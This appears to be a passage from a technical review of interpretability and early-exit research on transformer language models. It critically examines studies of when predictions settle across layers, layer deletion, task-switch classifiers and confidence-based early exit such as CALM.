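In some Pythia models, the distribution became more spread out in the last layers, although sharpening should concentrate probability on fewer tokens. Lad and colleagues interpret this as a correction for overconfidence. The version published at NeurIPS 2025, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, calls the stage "residual calibration", which fits the Pythia result better than "sharpening" because calibration can raise or lower confidence.

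Lad and colleagues deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. The models kept 72–95% of their original top-1 predictions without retraining. Changes to the middle layers did little damage, while changes to the first and final layers did the most.

When the last layer is deleted, the model applies its output step to the vector from the layer before, just as the logit lens does. Its top token therefore changes only for predictions that hadn't yet settled at that earlier layer, which would be about a third of them in Geva and colleagues' 24-layer GPT-2. So the damage from deleting the last layer doesn't show that settled predictions need it. Deleting an earlier layer is harder to interpret, because it also changes the input to every later layer.

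### A classifier for the current "task"

Lioubashevski and colleagues propose that the model first determines the top token, then switches to a second task of determining the runner-up, and so on. Each switch happens when the token at the current rank settles, and the model then keeps that token in place. This would explain why the ranks tend to settle in order.

To test the proposal, the researchers trained a logistic-regression classifier to recognize the current task from the vector at a single layer. If first place settles at layer 30 and second place at layer 34, the vectors up to layer 30 belong to task 1 and those from layers 31 to 34 belong to task 2. They balanced the data so that every layer was equally represented in each task and the classifier couldn't succeed just by recognizing the layer number.

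| Model | Number of tasks | Classifier accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, trained | 5 | 91.4% | 20.0% |
| GPT2-XL, random weights | 3 | 86.1% | 33.3% |
| ViT-L/16 | 5 | 63.8% | 20.0% |
| Whisper-large | 4 | 52.7% | 25.0% |

The two GPT2-XL results are less similar than they look, because the classifier for the random-weight model had only three tasks to tell apart. The trained model's result is 89% of the way from chance to a perfect score, compared with 79% for the random-weight model. Classifiers given random vectors performed at about chance in all four cases.

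These results show that the vectors contain information related to which ranks have settled, but it need not be a signal to change tasks. Even when the layers are balanced across tasks, the tasks come from different kinds of prediction. For example, a vector from layer 30 belongs to task 5 only if the top four ranks have already settled, which suggests an unusually clear prediction, but it belongs to task 1 if first place is still open or has only just settled. The classifier could separate the two tasks by recognizing easy predictions or large gaps between logits.

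The classifier could also score well by recognizing the prediction a vector came from, if vectors from the same prediction were in both the training and test sets. One prediction can supply several vectors for the same task, and vectors from neighbouring layers are very similar. The researchers used five-fold cross-validation, which trains the classifier on four fifths of the data and tests it on the rest, but they don't mention keeping vectors from the same prediction together.

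This shortcut would work especially well with random weights. If every layer adds an independent update of equal size, the cosine similarity between a prediction's vectors after layers $\ell$ and $m$, with $\ell < m$, is about

$$\sqrt{\ell/m}.$$

This is 0.98 for layers 31 and 32, and still 0.87 for layers 31 and 41, the full range used for the random-weight classifier. The accuracy for each task also fits this explanation. It was 78% for task 1 and 97% for task 3, whose data probably comes from fewer predictions and so contains more near-duplicates. Testing the classifier on texts it had never seen would show how much of its accuracy depends on near-duplicates.

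### Moving a vector to another position

Lioubashevski and colleagues also tried to cause a switch directly for 200 pairs of positions from five news texts, using the following steps.

1. They ran GPT2-XL on a text, stored every vector and found the settling layer at each position.
2. They chose two positions at most 40 tokens apart where the model's final prediction was the same but the settling layers were at least 10 apart. In their example, the model predicts "artist" both after "wanted", where it settles at layer 25, and after "the", where it settles at layer 40.
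3. They took the output of layer 25 at "wanted", used it as the input to layer 26 at "the", and ran the remaining layers.
4. They checked whether "artist" now settled at layer 26 in the second position.
5. They repeated this with the outputs of the five layers before layer 25 and the five after it, each time inserting the vector one layer later than its source.

Vectors from the settling layer or later usually made the prediction settle at the insertion layer, while vectors from earlier layers almost never did. The pattern was similar for 200 pairs of images in ViT-L/16 and 200 pairs of tokens in Whisper. Lioubashevski and colleagues compare the sharp change to flipping a switch that then stays on.

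The design nearly guarantees this result for vectors taken after settling, even without a signal that the first task is complete. Such a vector already gives "artist" when read with the logit lens, and "artist" is also the final prediction at the position that receives it. A leading token stays first unless later layers close its gap to a rival, and in the original run the layers after 25 never did so. The updates at the new position should be similar, because they come from the same layers, start from the same vector and use nearby context. "Artist" will then usually stay first from layer 26 onward, which makes layer 26 the settling layer unless "artist" already led at layer 25 in the second position.

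Most of the failures with earlier vectors are just as easy to explain. In the original run, "artist" settled five layers after layer 20, so there is little reason to expect it to settle at layer 21 in the new position.

The exception is the vector from layer 24. In the original run, the next layer made "artist" the top prediction, and it stayed on top through the remaining layers. If the same happened at the new position, "artist" would settle at layer 25, the insertion layer, and the test would count this as a success. This almost never happened in the study. The different context may have weakened the update, or the code may have counted the inserted vector itself as the reading for the insertion layer, in which case the sharp change would follow almost by definition. The task account doesn't explain this result either, because layer 25 should be able to finish the first task from the layer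 24 vector.

The experiment also measures only when first place settles, so it doesn't show that the model then begins to work on second place. A stronger test would add only the direction that the classifier uses to tell task 1 from task 2, adjusted so that it doesn't change the current logits. If first place then stopped changing while second place began to settle, that would be good evidence that the model switches from one task to the other.

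### When the runner-up is right

Lioubashevski and colleagues also suggest that a model needs enough layers after settling on its top prediction to make a meaningful second choice. When GPT2-XL's top prediction was wrong, its second choice was the actual next word 31.99% of the time if that choice had settled at least seven layers before the output, compared with 17.14% if it was only determined in the last layer.

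A program that samples could use this difference to identify second choices that are more likely to be right. But the difference may come from the predicted probabilities themselves. Suppose the model gives its top two tokens probabilities of 45% and 40%, and these probabilities are accurate. When the first token is wrong, the second is right $0.40/0.55 = 73\%$ of the time. If the probabilities are 10% and 9%, the second is right only $0.09/0.90 = 10\%$ of the time. A second choice that is far ahead of the third is both more likely to be right and harder for later layers to displace.

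Comparing second choices with the same final probability would distinguish between these explanations. The result is also little evidence that the very last layers help, because in the more accurate group they left second place unchanged.

Lioubashevski and colleagues reasonably point out that studies that remove layers from a model often check only the top-1 prediction, so a layer that mainly improves the runners-up would look unnecessary. Removing that layer would still affect text generated by sampling, which sometimes picks the runners-up.

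### Deciding when to stop

Early exit is a practical test of how much the late layers matter. The settling layer can be identified only after the full pass, so an exit rule has to predict from the layers already run whether the current top token will also be the final one.

Geva and colleagues based such a rule on the clusters that the ten largest feed-forward sub-updates belong to. For 10,000 Wikipedia examples, they recorded these clusters at each layer of WikiLM, and whether the prediction settled there. On new text, the model stops at a layer if the active clusters are more similar to those recorded when the prediction settled at that layer than to those recorded at later layers when it did not settle there.

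The token predicted at the exit layer matched the final prediction 94.1% of the time. When it matched, the rule skipped an average of 3.2 of the 16 layers, or 20% of the computation. Simple classifiers applied to the residual stream did about as well, matching 94.4% of the time and skipping 18.8% of the layers. Geva and colleagues' settling counts for WikiLM imply that a perfect rule, stopping at the settling layer, would skip between five and seven layers.

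Agreement of 94.1% may also be too low for longer text. If mismatches were independent, the chance of 20 matching tokens in a row would be $0.941^{20}$, or about 30%. After a mismatch, the model has to continue from different text.

Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling*, addressed this by setting a limit on changes to the whole output. Their system, CALM, stops when a confidence score reaches a threshold. They tested three scores:

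- the gap between the two highest probabilities, called the softmax response;
- the cosine similarity between the vectors from the last two layers, which is high when the vector has nearly stopped changing direction;
- a small classifier trained to predict whether the current top token will be the final one.

CALM uses sample prompts to choose a threshold that keeps the average difference from the full model's text below a tolerance $\delta$ with 95% confidence. This guarantee holds only if new prompts come from the same source as the samples. Schuster and colleagues found that a changed token does more damage early in a text, because more tokens follow it. CALM can therefore start with a stricter threshold and relax it as the text continues.

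"Confident Adaptive Language Modeling" tests CALM on T5, which uses an encoder to read the input and an eight-layer decoder to write the output. The table shows results for the softmax response.

| Task | Tolerance $\delta$ | Average decoder layers used | Estimated speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.10 | 5.73 | 1.41 times |
| News summaries | 0.25 | 2.62 | 2.57 times |
| English to French | 0.10 | 3.35 | 2.01 times |
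| English to French | 0.25 | 1.76 | 2.83 times |
| Answering questions | 0.10 | 1.65 | 1.63 times |
| Answering questions | 0.25 | 1.03 | 1.88 times |

A perfect rule that stopped at the first layer to match the final prediction would have used an average of 1.5 layers for the summaries, 1.3 for the translations and 1.2 for the answers. At the stricter tolerance, the real rule used almost four times as many layers for the summaries. Much of that difference arises because the real rule has to be applied before the final prediction is available.

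The savings are larger than Geva and colleagues' partly because Schuster and colleagues trained every decoder layer to predict the next token, with more weight on the higher layers. Ordinary language models are trained only on the last layer's output, so training does less to make their early layers' predictions readable. CALM's figures therefore don't show the layer at which predictions settle in ordinary models.

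Checking whether to exit also takes computation. The softmax response needs a score for every token in the vocabulary at every layer. For summaries at the stricter tolerance, it more than doubled the decoder's total arithmetic, even though the model used fewer layers. The method still saved time because the check could run in parallel with the next layer.

### What later tokens miss

Skipping layers for one token also affects the tokens after it. Attention at layer 6 uses the vectors that earlier positions had after layer 5. If the model stopped at layer 2 for an earlier token, that token has no vector for layer 5. CALM supplies the missing vectors by copying the exit layer's vector to every skipped layer.

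Schuster and colleagues found that copying did almost no harm to summaries when they tested it with the perfect rule, which always picks the token that the full stack of layers would rank first. The model used an average of only 1.53 of its eight layers, and its summaries scored 38.24 on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference summary, compared with 38.32 for the full model.

Each layer applies its own matrices to earlier vectors to produce the keys and values that attention uses. When Schuster and colleagues copied the exit layer's keys and values to the skipped layers instead of recomputing them for each layer, the score fell to 23.02. A skipped layer therefore still needs some computation, although the program can do this for all of them at once.

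Copied vectors may do less harm in T5 than in most models, because its encoder always runs all its layers on the whole article and every decoder layer that runs can use the result. In Csordás and colleagues' study of Llama 3.1 70B, skipping a layer in the second half of the model had little effect on later tokens, which gives some reason to expect that copied vectors do little harm in ordinary language models too. But they skipped one layer at a time, while an early exit can skip many.

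### Exit rules for GPT2-XL

Lioubashevski and colleagues turned their task classifier into an exit rule that stops at the first layer classified as task 2. They compared it with two of CALM's scores on GPT2-XL, measuring how often the chosen token was the actual next word. In the preprint, each rule's highest accuracy was as follows.

| Rule | Accuracy | Speedup ratio | Share of layers skipped (calculated) |
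|---|---|---|---|
| Task classifier | 40.0% | 1.185 | 15.6% |
| Cosine similarity | 37.5% | 1.003 | 0.3% |
| Softmax response | 35.9% | 1.126 | 11.2% |

Comparing the rules at similar savings is fairer than comparing their highest accuracies, which is misleading because a strict enough threshold on either of CALM's scores makes the model run every layer and match the full model's accuracy. With a looser threshold, cosine similarity reached a ratio of 1.197 but was only 33.3% accurate, so the task classifier still did better.

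The comparison leaves out the most similar alternative, CALM's trained classifier. Geva and colleagues also used logistic regression to predict settling from the residual stream. The task classifier may work well simply because training a classifier on a model's vectors is a good way to predict settling, whether or not the model has separate tasks. The untrained scores are also at a disadvantage because GPT2-XL wasn't trained to make predictions at intermediate layers.

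Lioubashevski and colleagues say in their published abstract that their rule balances performance and efficiency better than existing methods, and in their plain-language summary that it saves time and computation without sacrificing accuracy. But in the preprint's experiment, the model still computed every layer so that later tokens had the vectors they needed. The ratios are estimates based on the number of layers, not measured running times. The researchers justify these estimates with CALM's finding that copying vectors does little harm, but that finding comes from an eight-layer decoder trained for early exit, not a 48-layer GPT2-XL.

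Gupta and colleagues also report "early exiting" experiments, in which the model still runs every layer. They used the tuned lens to measure how often each layer's top token matched the final prediction. At layer 10, a match was almost twice as likely when that prediction was a function word or punctuation mark as when it was a content word. In factual answers, the first token matched at a later layer than the tokens after it.

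These results suggest where an early exit could save the most computation, but they don't provide a rule for when to exit, because a program has to decide using only the current top token, before the final token is available. Predictions of "the" tend to settle early, but the very common tokens that rank first at layer 1 are usually replaced later, so stopping there whenever "the" ranks first would usually produce the wrong token.

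### How much depth newer models could skip

In Lad and colleagues' 2025 revision, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2 models show patterns similar to those of the older models when layers are deleted or swapped. A model that keeps most of its predictions after losing one layer might not keep them after losing ten.

*SHARP* (2025) reuses one layer's weights in neighbouring layers to reduce the number of separate feed-forward steps, and adds parameters to recover the lost performance. This worked better in later layers than in earlier ones. The method leaves the first and last layers unchanged because they seem to be important or behave differently. These results suggest that many late layers do similar work, but reusing a layer's weights is different from skipping the layer.

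Hu's 2026 measurements give a rough limit for one newer model. In gpt-oss-20B, with its median settling depth of 0.87 and 85% of predictions settling in the last quarter, even a perfect rule could skip at most 13% of the layers for half of the tokens and 25% for another 35%. If it could skip every layer for the remaining 15%, the average saving would be

$$0.50 \times 13\% + 0.35 \times 25\% + 0.15 \times 100\% \approx 30\%.$$

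The limit for a rule that waits for the settling layer must be lower, since no prediction can skip the whole network. In Llama-3.1-8B, 67% of predictions settled before the last quarter, so such a rule would save at least about 17%. Stopping at first arrival could save more in both models, but the program would have to recognize the right token before it settled.
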